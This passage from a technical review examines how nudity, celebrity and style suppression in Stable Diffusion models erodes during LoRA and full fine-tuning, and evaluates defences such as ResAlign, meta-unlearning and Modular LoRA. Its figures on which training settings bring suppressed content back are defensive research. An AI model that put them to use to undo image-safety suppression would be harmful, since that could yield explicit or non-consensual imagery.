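
The results of Kim and colleagues' larger nudity test are less alarming than the last row. Averaged over four prompt sets, the nudity rate rose by 7.5 points when suppression and fine-tuning both used a LoRA and by 6.3 points when both used full training, and the fully trained model ended with the higher rate. The suppression runs also differed in learning rate (the size of each correction to the weights), which was ten times higher for the ESD LoRA than for full ESD training. Kim and colleagues did not test the fourth combination, suppression by LoRA followed by full fine-tuning.

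A LoRA can be expected to be good at undoing another LoRA, because both make low-rank changes to the weights. If the suppression added a rank-8 change to a weight matrix, a customer's rank-8 LoRA on the same matrix can cancel it exactly, but it can cancel only part of a change spread over more than eight directions. For example, if a change has strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1 in four independent directions, the best rank-1 addition removes the strongest, which accounts for 16 of the total squared strength of 22, or 73%.

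This can't be the whole explanation, though. With one encoding per concept, the rank of UCE's change to each matrix is at most the number of redirected concepts, so it is at most five when the edit suppresses five celebrities. A rank-8 LoRA could cancel that edit completely, yet Suriyakumar and colleagues didn't see suppressed concepts return when they trained a LoRA on UCE models. Training on harmless pictures won't necessarily make a LoRA cancel an edit, even when it can.

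SPQR offers the broadest comparison. Alam and colleagues fine-tuned each model on COCO photographs in three ways:

| Method | $R$, full training | $R$, cross-attention only | $R$, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 0.726 | 0.869 | 1.000 |
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.980 |
| ScissorHands | 0.477 | 0.712 | 0.960 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.950 |
| EraseDiff | 0.726 | 0.692 | 0.942 |
| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.549 | 0.923 |
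| UCE | 0.942 | 0.786 | 0.819 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.670 |
| SPM | 0.684 | 0.619 | 0.571 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.149 | 0.113 | 0.146 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.120 | 0.087 |

They describe LoRA training as the mildest of the three. That holds for six methods, counting MACE, which does only slightly better with a LoRA than with full training. RECE scores the same with both, while UCE, SPM, AdvUnlearn and, very slightly, Forget-Me-Not do worse with a LoRA. A provider that tested UCE only with full training would therefore miss its worse result with a LoRA, even though most of the provider's customers would use one.

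The UCE scores also conflict with tests by Suriyakumar and colleagues, in which almost none of the suppressed content came back after either LoRA or cross-attention training. One possible reason is that they suppressed names, whereas SPQR measures a broad range of harmful content that a prompt can describe in many ways.

Results for ResAlign, the suppression method designed to withstand later training, show most clearly that neither kind of fine-tuning is always harsher. Li, Gu and colleagues simulated a customer's fine-tuning while suppressing nudity. They made three versions of the model, which differed in the kind of fine-tuning they simulated, and then measured nudity after real fine-tuning:

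| Fine-tuning simulated during suppression | Nudity after full training | Nudity after a LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Full training only | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| LoRA only | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| Both | 3.0% | 5.1% |

Each specialised version did worse with the kind of training it wasn't specialised for. Testing only one kind could have put either of the first two versions ahead, depending on which kind was chosen.

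### What else differed between the runs

When a LoRA run and a full run give different results, the cause may be something other than the LoRA. The two runs often differ in length and learning rate, too:

| Test | Full training | LoRA training |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 5,000 steps of 4 pictures, learning rate $10^{-5}$ | 5,000 steps of 4 pictures, learning rate $10^{-4}$ |
| Alam and colleagues | 10 to 20 passes through about 5,000 pictures, $10^{-4}$ | 1 to 3 passes, $10^{-4}$ |
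| Suriyakumar and colleagues | 1,000 steps, for UCE only | 1,000 steps |

In SPQR, full training used 50,000 to 100,000 pictures, counting repeats, while LoRA training used only 5,000 to 15,000. LoRA could look milder simply because its training was shorter. Alam and colleagues also list a 500-step warm-up, during which the learning rate normally climbs to its full value. The shortest LoRA run made one pass through 5,000 pictures, which takes about 313 steps at 16 pictures per step. If the warm-up was active, that run ended with the learning rate at 63% of its intended value.

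Using one learning rate for both kinds of training can also bias the comparison. According to Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face's scripts recommend $10^{-5}$ for full training and $10^{-4}$ for a LoRA. SPQR uses $10^{-4}$ for both, which is ten times the recommended rate for full training and could make full training look unusually destructive.

The runs also train different parts of the model. SPQR's full training changes the whole image network but not the text encoder. SPQR says in its main text that the LoRA is applied to both, but its settings table lists only attention matrices of the image network. Whether the LoRA trains the text encoder matters for AdvUnlearn, whose suppression is there. If the LoRA did train the encoder, that alone could explain why AdvUnlearn scored lower with a LoRA than with full training.

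Li, Gu and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by always training the part of the model responsible for the suppression. They trained AdvUnlearn's text encoder and the small adapters that Receler adds, along with the image network. This may be one reason why Receler's nudity rate rose from 6.3% to 14.2% or 18.3%, depending on the pictures used, although Receler had held up well in tests with golf balls and Van Gogh's style. A tester should train those parts too if customers can, and otherwise leave them frozen.

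### A comparison that would settle it

A fair test would apply the same suppression method in two ways and fine-tune each resulting model with both LoRA and full training, including the combination that Kim and colleagues left out. All four combinations would use the same pictures, captions and starting level of suppression. The full-training runs should change only the matrices to which the LoRA attaches, so that the two kinds of fine-tuning differ only in whether the change to those matrices has a limited rank. Another run that trains the whole image network would show how much difference training the other layers makes.

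The runs should also be compared when they have learned the new task equally well, not after the same number of steps. Suppose the tester measures the distance between the model's drawings and the studio's with kernel inception distance, where lower is better. The results might look like this:

| Run | Distance from the studio's style | Harmful-output rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full training, 1,000 steps | 0.04 | 10% |
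| LoRA, 1,000 steps | 0.08 | 5% |
| LoRA, 4,000 steps | 0.04 | 11% |

In this invented example, the LoRA looks twice as safe as the fully trained model after 1,000 steps, but only because it has barely learned the style. Once its drawings are as good as the fully trained model's, it is no safer. A studio would keep training until it liked the drawings, so the last row is the relevant one.

To make this comparison, the tester should save each model at several points during training and plot the harmful-output rate against the distance from the studio's style. The tester should choose a learning rate for each kind of training and use at least three random seeds to see whether the gap between the curves is larger than the variation between runs.

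### Rank and learning rate

Alam and colleagues tested LoRAs of rank 4, 8 and 16 on four suppression methods and three versions of Stable Diffusion. In all twelve cases, $R$ fell as the rank rose. These are the scores for version 1.5:

| Method | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.981 | 0.942 | 0.867 |
| UCE | 0.923 | 0.819 | 0.671 |
| SPM | 0.742 | 0.571 | 0.398 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.194 | 0.087 | 0.061 |

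They explain this by saying that a higher-rank LoRA has more freedom to change the model. But full training has no rank limit, and UCE's $R$ was higher after full training (0.942) than with any of the three LoRAs. SPM and AdvUnlearn also scored higher after full training than with a LoRA of rank 8 or 16. Only ESD's scores fit the explanation throughout, which is another sign that the full and LoRA runs in SPQR differed in more than rank.

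The scaling constant $a$ is another complication, because the model multiplies the LoRA's matrices by $a/r$. Alam and colleagues list $a=16$ for their standard rank of 8, which gives a factor of 2. If they kept $a$ at 16 throughout, the factor was 4 at rank 4 and 1 at rank 16, but if they raised $a$ in proportion to the rank, it was always 2. A tester should record both $a$ and the rank, since two LoRAs of the same rank can train quite differently if $a$ differs.

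A higher learning rate generally brings suppressed concepts back sooner. Kim and colleagues observed this but give no figures. They also found that a very low learning rate made training unstable or slowed the learning of the new style so much that a fair comparison was difficult. If suppressed concepts rarely return, that is therefore weak evidence of safety when the model has hardly learned the customer's pictures.

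Alam and colleagues varied the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ and report that $R$ fell smoothly as the rate increased, while the order of the suppression methods stayed the same. They say their main setting is in the middle of this range, but the value they list, $10^{-4}$, is at the top. Anyone repeating the benchmark will need to know which rate was used before comparing scores.

At least one suppressed model, ResAlign, doesn't follow this pattern. Li, Gu and colleagues trained LoRAs on it with DiffusionDB at fixed learning rates from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, a 200-fold range. The nudity rate stayed between 4.3% and 6.9%, with no clear trend. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, made more difference. The nudity rate was 1.2% with SGD, 4.8% with AdamW and 6.9% with Adam. SGD normally changes the weights much less at the same learning rate, so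 its low nudity rate may only mean that the model learned less. AdamW is the sensible choice for a test because it is the default in the common training scripts.

### Number of steps and pictures

Suppression can weaken within a few dozen fine-tuning steps. Suriyakumar and colleagues suppressed ten celebrities with MACE, then trained a LoRA on 250 portraits of other people. After 20 steps, the face classifier recognised the suppressed celebrities in 12% of images. With 50 portraits and 1,000 steps, the figure was 16%. The celebrities reappeared more often when the LoRA was trained for more steps or on more portraits.

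The number of fine-tuning pictures affects both when nudity appears and how often. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned ESD and SDD models on between 5 and 848 Pokémon pictures and generated 1,000 images at each checkpoint, using prompts made of a country's name and "body". With the small sets, unsafe images appeared early, then levelled off or became rarer as the model overfitted. Unsafe images kept increasing with the large sets, reaching about 70% of the output for some SDD models.

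Runs that compare training sets of different sizes should all use the same number of steps, so the model sees each picture in a smaller set more often. In a run of 5,000 steps with four pictures per step, it sees each picture about 24 times if there are 848 of them, and 4,000 times if there are five. After that many repeats, it may draw something like a Pokémon whatever the prompt says. If it does, the harmful-output rate falls because the model is ignoring prompts, even though the suppression hasn't recovered.

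A tester who measures only the final model could therefore miss the worst point of a small run, which might be where a customer stops training. Li, Gu and colleagues also found that the nudity rates of existing suppressed models rose quickly and fluctuated noticeably between checkpoints. Saving the model after 20, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 steps would cover the lengths in these experiments with little extra computation during training.

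When a tester measures seven checkpoints, the highest result will usually be above the true rate at that checkpoint, because the measurements are noisy. With 400 pictures per checkpoint and a true rate of 4.5% throughout, one of the seven could easily show 6% or more by chance. The tester should therefore generate a fresh set of pictures from the worst checkpoint and report the rate from that set.

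### Choosing the pictures

Kim and colleagues saw models lose more of their safety when the fine-tuning pictures were closer to the suppressed concept. A tester should therefore use at least one set of pictures with no people in it, so that any return of nudity is hard to blame on the pictures.

Li, Gu and colleagues' results show that closeness can be hard to judge. They fine-tuned eight existing suppressed models on DreamBench++ and on DiffusionDB, and all eight produced more nudity after training on DiffusionDB. RECE's nudity rate rose from 4.3% to 7.4% with DreamBench++ and to 11.6% with DiffusionDB. Stable Diffusion generated the images in DiffusionDB, so training on them may partly teach a suppressed model to imitate its base model again.

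DiffusionDB may also contain unsafe pictures. The publisher of DreamBench++ certifies that it has none, but Li, Gu and colleagues mention no such check for DiffusionDB. In another experiment, they mixed sexually explicit pictures into the training data. Once these made up 20% of the set, most of the existing suppressed models produced nudity almost as often as the base model. A test of harmless fine-tuning therefore needs people to check the training pictures, or at least a large sample of them.

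Captions can matter even when the pictures are ordinary. Alam and colleagues fine-tuned the models on COCO photographs with translated captions, about 5,000 for each language. They also used art and medical scans. Here are the $R$ scores after full training for five of the eleven methods:

| Method | English | Arabic | Hindi | Spanish | French | Art | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.398 | 0.278 | 0.606 | 0.697 |
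| MACE | 0.657 | 0.979 | 0.606 | 0.726 | 0.712 | 0.852 | 0.786 |
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.605 | 0.697 | 0.786 | 0.869 | 0.769 | 0.941 |
| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.275 | 0.278 | 0.449 | 0.360 | 0.691 | 0.960 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.506 | 0.516 | 0.677 | 0.582 | 0.742 | 0.951 |

Hindi captions gave a lower $R$ than English captions for all eleven methods, Arabic for ten, Spanish for eight and French for only five. Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder was trained mainly on English captions, so it probably turns Hindi and Arabic into encodings that were rare in the image network's training. Fitting pictures to these encodings may require larger weight changes, which a tester could measure. A provider with customers in India should not rely on a test that used only English captions.

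Fine-tuning on medical pictures gave a higher $R$ than fine-tuning on English-captioned photographs for ten of the eleven methods, but this may make it look much safer than it is. The medical pictures were mostly chest X-rays and brain scans, and after 10 to 20 passes over them, a model may produce something like an X-ray when prompted for a nude person. SPQR's scores for prompt-following and image quality come from before fine-tuning, so they can't rule this out.

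Art is closer to the games studio's case. Alam and colleagues used digital illustrations, anime, comics and stylised portraits. Seven methods scored higher after training on art than on photographs, but ESD, SPM, UCE and RECE scored lower. UCE and RECE look best on photographs, so a studio that chose one of them for its SPQR score should test it on drawings. The detectors may miss more nudity in drawings than in photographs, which would make the scores for art too high.

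### A small set of runs

Six runs would cover most of these choices without testing every combination:

| Run | Training pictures | What to train |
|---|---|---|
| Style LoRA | Several hundred drawings without people | LoRA of rank 16 on the attention layers |
| Full style training | The same drawings | Whole image network |
| Personal object | Five photographs of one dog or pair of shoes | DreamBooth with a LoRA |
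| Personal face | Five photographs of a consenting adult | DreamBooth with a LoRA |
| General photographs | About 5,000 COCO photographs with English captions | Whole image network |
| Another language | The same photographs with Hindi captions, or in a language customers use | Whole image network |

The drawings should come from the customer if possible. Otherwise the Pokémon set is a good substitute, because others can repeat the test and compare their results with Kim and colleagues'. Rank 16 is the highest LoRA rank that Alam and colleagues tried, and it weakened suppression most. Both style runs would match Kim and colleagues' settings with 5,000 steps, four pictures per step, and learning rates of $10^{-4}$ for the LoRA and $10^{-5}$ for full training. The two photograph runs should have the same length and learning rate, so that only the captions differ.

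If the suppression is in the text encoder or in added adapters, and customers can train that part, the tester should repeat the style LoRA with it trainable. With three seeds each, the six runs require 18 trained models, plus the matching control runs on the base model. A provider with less computing power could start with the style LoRA and the personal-face run, because they need little compute and resemble what many customers do.

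In both personal runs, the suppressed model should generate the extra class pictures that DreamBooth needs. The early checkpoints matter most in these runs because the model overfits quickly on five pictures.

Existing tests only partly cover personal fine-tuning. SPQR gives LoRA personalisation as an example of the risk, but its LoRAs were trained on thousands of general photographs. The published rates from Kim and colleagues' sneaker experiment are for the base model, not the suppressed model that a customer would use. Li, Gu and colleagues used DreamBooth on five dog photographs and found nudity in 0.2% of ResAlign's images, compared with 36.5% for the base model. That test included no older suppression method. Li, Xiong and colleagues compared several established methods after training on four dog photographs, but the concept they suppressed was guns.

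The evidence is thinnest for faces, where the harm could be greatest. Kim and colleagues report that a suppressed model could produce nude images of a person after they used DreamBooth to teach it that person's face. They withheld the results for ethical reasons, so there is no published rate for comparison. Li, Gu and colleagues taught ResAlign individual faces with SVDiff, a method that adjusts only the strengths of the existing directions in each weight matrix, and measured nudity in 0.5% of images. They used general sexual prompts, so this figure doesn't show how often the model would generate nude images of the person whose face it had learned.

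## Keeping a model safe through fine-tuning

A developer can prepare a model before release to help its suppression of unsafe content survive later training, keep the suppression separate during fine-tuning, or restore it afterwards. The last two methods are simpler, but they depend on whoever fine-tunes the model, so only the first can work once anyone can download the weights.

### ResAlign: suppressing nudity in the fine-tuned model too

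Ordinary suppression methods reduce the harmful output of the model as it stands. ResAlign, from Li, Gu and colleagues, also tries to reduce the harmful output of the model a customer will have after fine-tuning. While suppressing nudity, the program repeatedly copies the model, fine-tunes the copy for a few steps, checks how much nudity the copy has relearned, and adjusts the original so that the next copy relearns less. The objective is

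$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)+\alpha L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)+\beta\big[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}})-L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big].$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights the developer will release and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ for the weights after the simulated fine-tuning. $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the ordinary diffusion loss on explicit pictures with its sign reversed, so lowering it makes the model worse at drawing them. $L_{\text{keep}}$ measures how far the model's noise estimates on harmless prompts are from the base model's.

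The terms combine to weight the released model's harmfulness by $1-\beta$ and the fine-tuned copy's by $\beta$. With $\beta=0.9$, the nudity rate was 1.7% after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ and 6.1% after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. With $\beta=1$, which gives the released model's harmfulness zero weight, the rates were 16.0% and 24.1%.

The difficult part is working out how a small change to the released weights would change the fine-tuned ones. Tracking this exactly through every training step takes so much memory that one A100 graphics processor can handle only three steps. Li, Gu and colleagues therefore treat fine-tuning as a single optimisation problem, known as a Moreau envelope:

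$$\theta_{\text{FT}}=\arg\min_{\theta'}\;L_{\text{FT}}(\theta')+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The fine-tuned weights should fit the customer's pictures (a low $L_{\text{FT}}$) while staying near the starting point, and $\gamma$ sets how far they may stray. This is reasonable for a short run at a low learning rate. At the minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\theta$ gives the gradient that ResAlign needs:

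$$g=(I+\gamma H)^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}).$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves. Where the loss curves sharply, fine-tuning ends at nearly the same weights wherever it starts, so the released weights matter less. For a single weight with a curvature of 0.5 and $\gamma=1$, the factor is 1/1.5, or 0.67, so moving the released weight by 0.03 moves the fine-tuned weight by 0.02.

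With 860 million weights, the program can't store $H$, let alone invert the matrix. It can cheaply multiply $H$ by a vector, though, so it starts from $x_0=0$ and repeats

$$x_{k+1}=\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}})-\gamma Hx_k$$

five times. In the single-weight example, with a harmful gradient of 1, this gives 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.688, close to the correct 0.667. With a curvature of 2 it gives 1, −1, 3, −5 and 11, when the answer is 0.33. The method therefore needs $\gamma$ times the largest curvature to stay below one. Li, Gu and colleagues found that five rounds were enough at $\gamma=1$ and that larger values made the results less stable.

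A model prepared for one kind of fine-tuning may become unsafe under another, so ResAlign varies the simulated runs. For each run, it samples the pictures, a learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, between 5 and 30 steps, full or LoRA training, one of two optimisers, and a loss with or without DreamBooth's extra term. It averages the gradients from several runs before updating the released weights.

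This variety lowers the nudity rate more than the gradient estimate does. Without any of ResAlign's additions, the rate after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ was 22.7%. Adding the gradient estimate lowered it only to 18.3%, varying the simulated pictures lowered it to 3.2%, and varying the training settings to 1.9%. The estimate still helps. In an early trial, Li, Gu and colleagues replaced it with a cruder one that treats the factor as exactly 1, and the rate after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB was 16% instead of 7%.

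### How well ResAlign works

These are the nudity rates, in percent, for four models protected with ResAlign. The last two are popular community versions of Stable Diffusion XL.

| Model and later fine-tuning | Before | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, full training | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, LoRA | 0.4 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| AnythingXL, LoRA | 1.5 | 6.2 | 8.7 |
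| PonyDiffusion, LoRA | 2.3 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, where other methods are available for comparison, ResAlign ended well below ESD, SafeGen and AdvUnlearn, which all exceeded 20% after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. RECE drifted only slightly more than ResAlign on that data, by 7.3 points against 6.7, so ResAlign's advantage over it there comes mostly from starting lower. After fine-tuning on DreamBench++, ResAlign drifted by 1.7 points and RECE by 3.1.

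DiffusionDB is also a slightly easier test for ResAlign than for other methods, because some of the prompts for ResAlign's simulated runs came from the same collection. Li, Gu and colleagues checked that no prompts overlapped, but the other methods' training didn't include that kind of picture.

The result was better in the test closest to the games studio's case, LoRA training on Pokémon pictures. After this training, 0.3% of the protected model's images contained nudity, compared with 32.7% for the base model trained the same way. The protected model learned the new style almost as well. Its DINO similarity to the training pictures was 0.433, compared with 0.455 for the base model.

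ResAlign's main fault is that training a model to do badly on explicit pictures can make it produce distorted images instead of clothed people. Li, Gu and colleagues show bodies with muscle-like deformations, pictures that never finish denoising, grid-shaped streaks and patches resembling scales. The kind of distortion varies between training runs with identical settings. Harmless prompts that resemble the unsafe ones can also cause distortions, and the researchers warn that some of the images may disturb viewers.

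The standard quality scores barely reflect this, because most COCO captions are unlike the prompts that cause trouble. FID on COCO captions was 18.2, against 16.9 for the base model, and the CLIP score was 31.0, against 31.2. A studio that generates pictures of people should test the model on a few hundred ordinary prompts about swimmers, dancers and patients, and count the spoiled pictures.

ResAlign can use a gentler suppression loss, such as ESD's. With that loss, refused prompts produce normal-looking pictures, but the nudity rate was 6.1% before fine-tuning and 8.2% or 11.8% after LoRA fine-tuning. Plain ESD started at a similar rate and rose much more, but it was tested with full fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much ResAlign contributed.

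Li, Gu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the protection. If fine-tuning makes small random changes to the weights that average zero, the expected rise in $L_{\text{harm}}$ is proportional to the sum of its curvatures, so ResAlign should move the weights toward flat regions, where small changes have little effect. But a customer's training moves the weights in a particular direction, which may be exactly the harmful one if the training repairs the side effects of suppression. A low sum also doesn't guarantee flatness, since curvatures of 5 and −5 add up to zero. Li, Gu and colleagues acknowledge both limits and present the argument as qualitative.

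ResAlign's developers report that preparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with it took 58 minutes on one A100, with memory use averaging about 25 gigabytes and peaking at 56. ESD took 14 minutes and AdvUnlearn three and a half hours.

### Meta-unlearning: making relearning damage the model

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, also simulate later fine-tuning, but they simulate an attacker who trains on the suppressed pictures. They add a second objective to an existing suppression method. After the simulated attack, the model should still be bad at the suppressed pictures, and it should also have become worse at related harmless ones. For a short attack with step size $\tau$, the added loss is approximately

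$$-L_F+\tau\lVert g_F\rVert^2+\tau\zeta\,g_F^\top g_K .$$

$L_F$ is the diffusion loss on the forbidden pictures, $g_F$ is its gradient, $g_K$ is the gradient for pictures the model should keep, and $\zeta$ sets the strength of the third term. Lowering the second term shrinks the gradient an attacker would follow, which slows relearning. Lowering the third makes $g_F$ and $g_K$ point in opposite directions, so each training step towards nudity damages nearby abilities, such as drawing skin.

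The dot product of the two gradients doesn't depend on their order, so a training step on harmless pictures should also make the model slightly worse at generating nudity. This may explain why a defence against attackers also helps keep the model safe during harmless training, at least when the customer's pictures resemble the ones the developer chose to keep.

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned six suppressed versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 300 steps on harmless pictures generated by FLUX.1. The table gives the percentage of nude images before and after fine-tuning.

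| Suppression method | On its own | With meta-unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, $\eta=1$ | 6.3 → 14.8 | 0 → 4.2 |
| ESD-u, $\eta=3$ | 3.5 → 6.3 | 0 → 2.8 |
| ESD on all weights, $\eta=3$ | 6.3 → 14.8 | 0 → 5.6 |
| SDD | 1.4 → 18.3 | 0 → 7.7 |
| UCE | 16.9 → 26.8 | 1.4 → 4.2 |
| RECE | 4.9 → 7.7 | 4.2 → 5.6 |

After fine-tuning, every model was safer with meta-unlearning than without it, but part of that gain existed before fine-tuning. For ESD-u with $\eta=3$, fine-tuning raised the rate by 2.8 points with or without meta-unlearning. All the percentages are multiples of 1/142, which suggests 142 test images, so RECE's final scores with and without meta-unlearning differ by only three images. The gains for SDD and UCE are too large to be chance.

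UCE kept celebrities' faces suppressed almost perfectly in earlier tests, but its rate for nudity in this table rose by ten points after harmless training. That rise is only just more than sampling error would explain, but it is another reason not to assume that a result for names applies to nudity.

Two other groups have tested meta-unlearning, both on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Li, Gu and colleagues measured nudity in 11.3% of images after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ and 15.2% after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. They describe this as better than the older methods in their main comparison, but AdvUnlearn had a lower rate after DreamBench++, 10.4%, and RECE had lower rates on both datasets.

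Aladawi and colleagues added meta-unlearning to ESD-u and ran their ten-stage test. Golf balls had returned at stage 1 with ESD-u alone. With meta-unlearning added, they never returned, and their highest detection rate fell from 75% to 22.5%. Van Gogh's style still returned, at stage 7 instead of stage 6, but its highest rate fell from 71% to 35%.

The training time is uncertain. Li, Gu and colleagues report 725 minutes, while Aladawi and colleagues report about two hours, perhaps because they used different settings. For Stable Diffusion XL, Gao and colleagues show example images but report no rates.

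### Projected gradient unlearning: a six-minute addition

Aladawi and colleagues' remedy starts from a model in which a concept has already been suppressed. The developer lists "retain concepts" that look like the suppressed one. If that is a golf ball, they might be pearls, marbles and eggs. The method runs the model on these prompts and records the inputs to each layer. It then finds the main directions of those inputs and builds a matrix $P$ that keeps only the part of a vector lying along them.

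Next, the program trains the model for another 100 steps. For models suppressed with ESD, it continues ESD's own training. For UCE and Receler, it uses the ordinary diffusion loss on the retain concepts. Before each update, it removes the protected part of the gradient $G$:

$$G\leftarrow G-GP.$$

The algorithm restricts only the developer's 100 steps. The customer's training program has no $P$ and can change the weights in any direction. The algorithm therefore doesn't guarantee that the suppression survives later fine-tuning, although Aladawi and colleagues write that it does.

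The procedure could still help for a different reason. In a linear layer, a training picture changes only the weights attached to inputs that the picture activates. Suppose a layer has two inputs and the retain concepts activate only the first. The extra steps then adjust only the weights on the second input. Fine-tuning on the customer's pictures does not change those adjustments if the pictures also activate only the first input, but it may erase them if the pictures activate both.

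In the test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the addition lowered the highest detection rate for Van Gogh's style in an ESD-u model from 71.4% to 28.6%, just under the 30% that counts as a return. Golf balls returned at stage 4 instead of stage 1 when the retain concepts looked like golf balls, but at stage 2 when they were related concepts such as tennis balls.

Other models gained less. Golf balls still returned at stage 4 with ESD-x, regardless of the settings, and the UCE model that had never suppressed golf balls did not improve. The best share of directions to protect differed between Van Gogh's style and golf balls. Van Gogh's style still returned at stage 8 under two of the four settings tried.

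These results lack an important control. The ESD models received 100 extra steps of suppression, which might have helped even without the projection. Running the same 100 steps with $P$ set to zero would show how much the projection adds. The method needs only six minutes and 12 gigabytes of memory, so it is easy to try, but the results here come only from its developers and cover one style and one object.

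### Teaching the model a replacement

Yuan and colleagues promise "irreversible" unlearning. Their method, DiMUM, trains the model to produce other pictures in response to prompts for the suppressed concept. To suppress Van Gogh's style, they paired prompts for it with Abstractionist pictures. They trained the model on these pairs with the ordinary diffusion loss, along with correctly captioned pictures in other styles.

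If this works, the model treats "Van Gogh" as meaning Abstractionism, and later training has nothing to repair. Yuan and colleagues tested this on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 already fine-tuned on 50 art styles. After suppressing Van Gogh's style, they trained the model for 10,000 steps on pictures in the other styles and recorded the highest share of test images that a classifier recognised as Van Gogh's.

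| Method | After 1,000 steps of suppression | After 2,000 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100% | 98% | 91% |
| SalUn | 78% | 39% | 9% |
| ScissorHands | 60% | 35% | 12% |
| DiMUM | 17% | 2% | 1% |

DiMUM's suppression was the most durable at every run length, and its replacement style mostly lasted too. After 5,000 steps of suppression, at least 91% of the images for Van Gogh prompts stayed Abstractionist throughout the later training. However, after this longest run, DiMUM's image quality was worse than SalUn's (an FID of 48.1 compared with 41.0, where lower is better), and SalUn's suppression was by then almost as durable. A run of 5,000 steps is also a quarter as long as the training that taught the model all 50 styles, so a comparable run on a whole image generator could require a lot of compute.

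"Irreversible" overstates these results. After later training on the same pictures the developer had chosen to preserve, the small ten-class generator showed the suppressed class again in up to 25% of images. Yuan and colleagues also did not test nudity. Captions can reassign the name of a style, but many prompts lead to nudity without naming it, and DiMUM changes the model's response only to the kinds of prompts it trains on.

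### Defences against deliberate retraining

*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) is meant to protect a model from someone who trains it on the forbidden pictures themselves. It alternates between lowering the diffusion loss on safe pictures and raising it on forbidden ones. In the second step, it also pushes the network's internal activations towards random noise, so that less information about the forbidden concept remains for later training to build on.

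This aim needs a different test from the games studio's. Abdalla and colleagues count GIFT as successful if a model trained on Van Gogh paintings fails to learn the style. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, GIFT prevented Van Gogh images for about 600 steps, after which the model mostly copied the training pictures and ignored the requested subject. A fine-tuning provider needs to know whether the style remains absent when customers train on something else. It also needs the model to learn new material easily, and such defences can make that harder. IMMA, an earlier method that makes a model a poor starting point for learning chosen concepts, protected as well as GIFT in Abdalla and colleagues' tests but damaged pictures of safe subjects more.

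IMMA, a defence built against attackers, may also help keep a model safe through harmless fine-tuning. Li, Gu and colleagues adapted it to nudity and measured nudity at 7.5% after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ and 13.2% after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. These results were better than those of meta-unlearning and slightly worse than those of RECE.

### Modular LoRA: taking the suppression off during training

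Kim and colleagues propose a much simpler remedy, in which the customer's training never touches the suppressed model. The developer applies suppression as a LoRA and keeps it in a separate file. For fine-tuning, the trainer removes this safety LoRA, trains the customer's LoRA on the base model, and then adds both:

$$W^\star=W_0+\Delta W_{\text{safe}}+\Delta W_{\text{ft}}^\star .$$

$W_0$ is a weight matrix of the base model, $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety LoRA, and $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}^\star$ is the customer's LoRA. The star means that this LoRA was trained without the safety LoRA in place.

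The idea follows from Kim and colleagues' evidence that a LoRA trained on a suppressed model learns to partly undo the suppression. In the example given with that evidence, cartoon training moved a suppressed weight from 0.6 back to 0.9. The weight starts at 1.0 in the base model, and cartoon training there should change it little, so adding the safety LoRA afterwards still lowers it to about 0.6.

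Kim and colleagues repeated their nudity test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with this procedure. The figures are percentages of images with exposed body parts. Both rows for each method start from the same safety LoRA.

| Method and procedure | Before | Pokémon | Naruto | Danbooru | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, ordinary LoRA | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 | 17.1 |
| ESD, Modular LoRA | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
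| SDD, ordinary LoRA | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 | 29.1 |
| SDD, Modular LoRA | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

With SDD, the final models produced less nudity than before the cartoon training. With ESD, the rate still nearly doubled after training on Danbooru. A LoRA trained on the base model can learn from the suggestive pictures in that dataset, and detaching the safety LoRA does not prevent this. On prompts that explicitly request nudity, the ESD model's rate rose from 8% to 19% after Danbooru training, compared with 50% for ordinary LoRA training.

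The gain was smaller for violent and disturbing content. The average rate after fine-tuning was 48.7% instead of 66.6%, but it was already 41.4% with the safety LoRA before fine-tuning. Modular LoRA can preserve only as much suppression as the developer initially achieved.

Modular LoRA hardly reduced performance on the new task. On DreamBooth subjects, it scored 0.735 on CLIP-I (0.731 with full training), 0.492 on DINO (0.479), and 0.238 on the match with the prompt (0.240). Two LoRAs trained separately can interfere with each other when combined, so a provider should check whether this happens with its own customers' styles.

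The working model has no suppression during training, so the safety LoRA needs to be attached when generating preview pictures or DreamBooth's extra class pictures.

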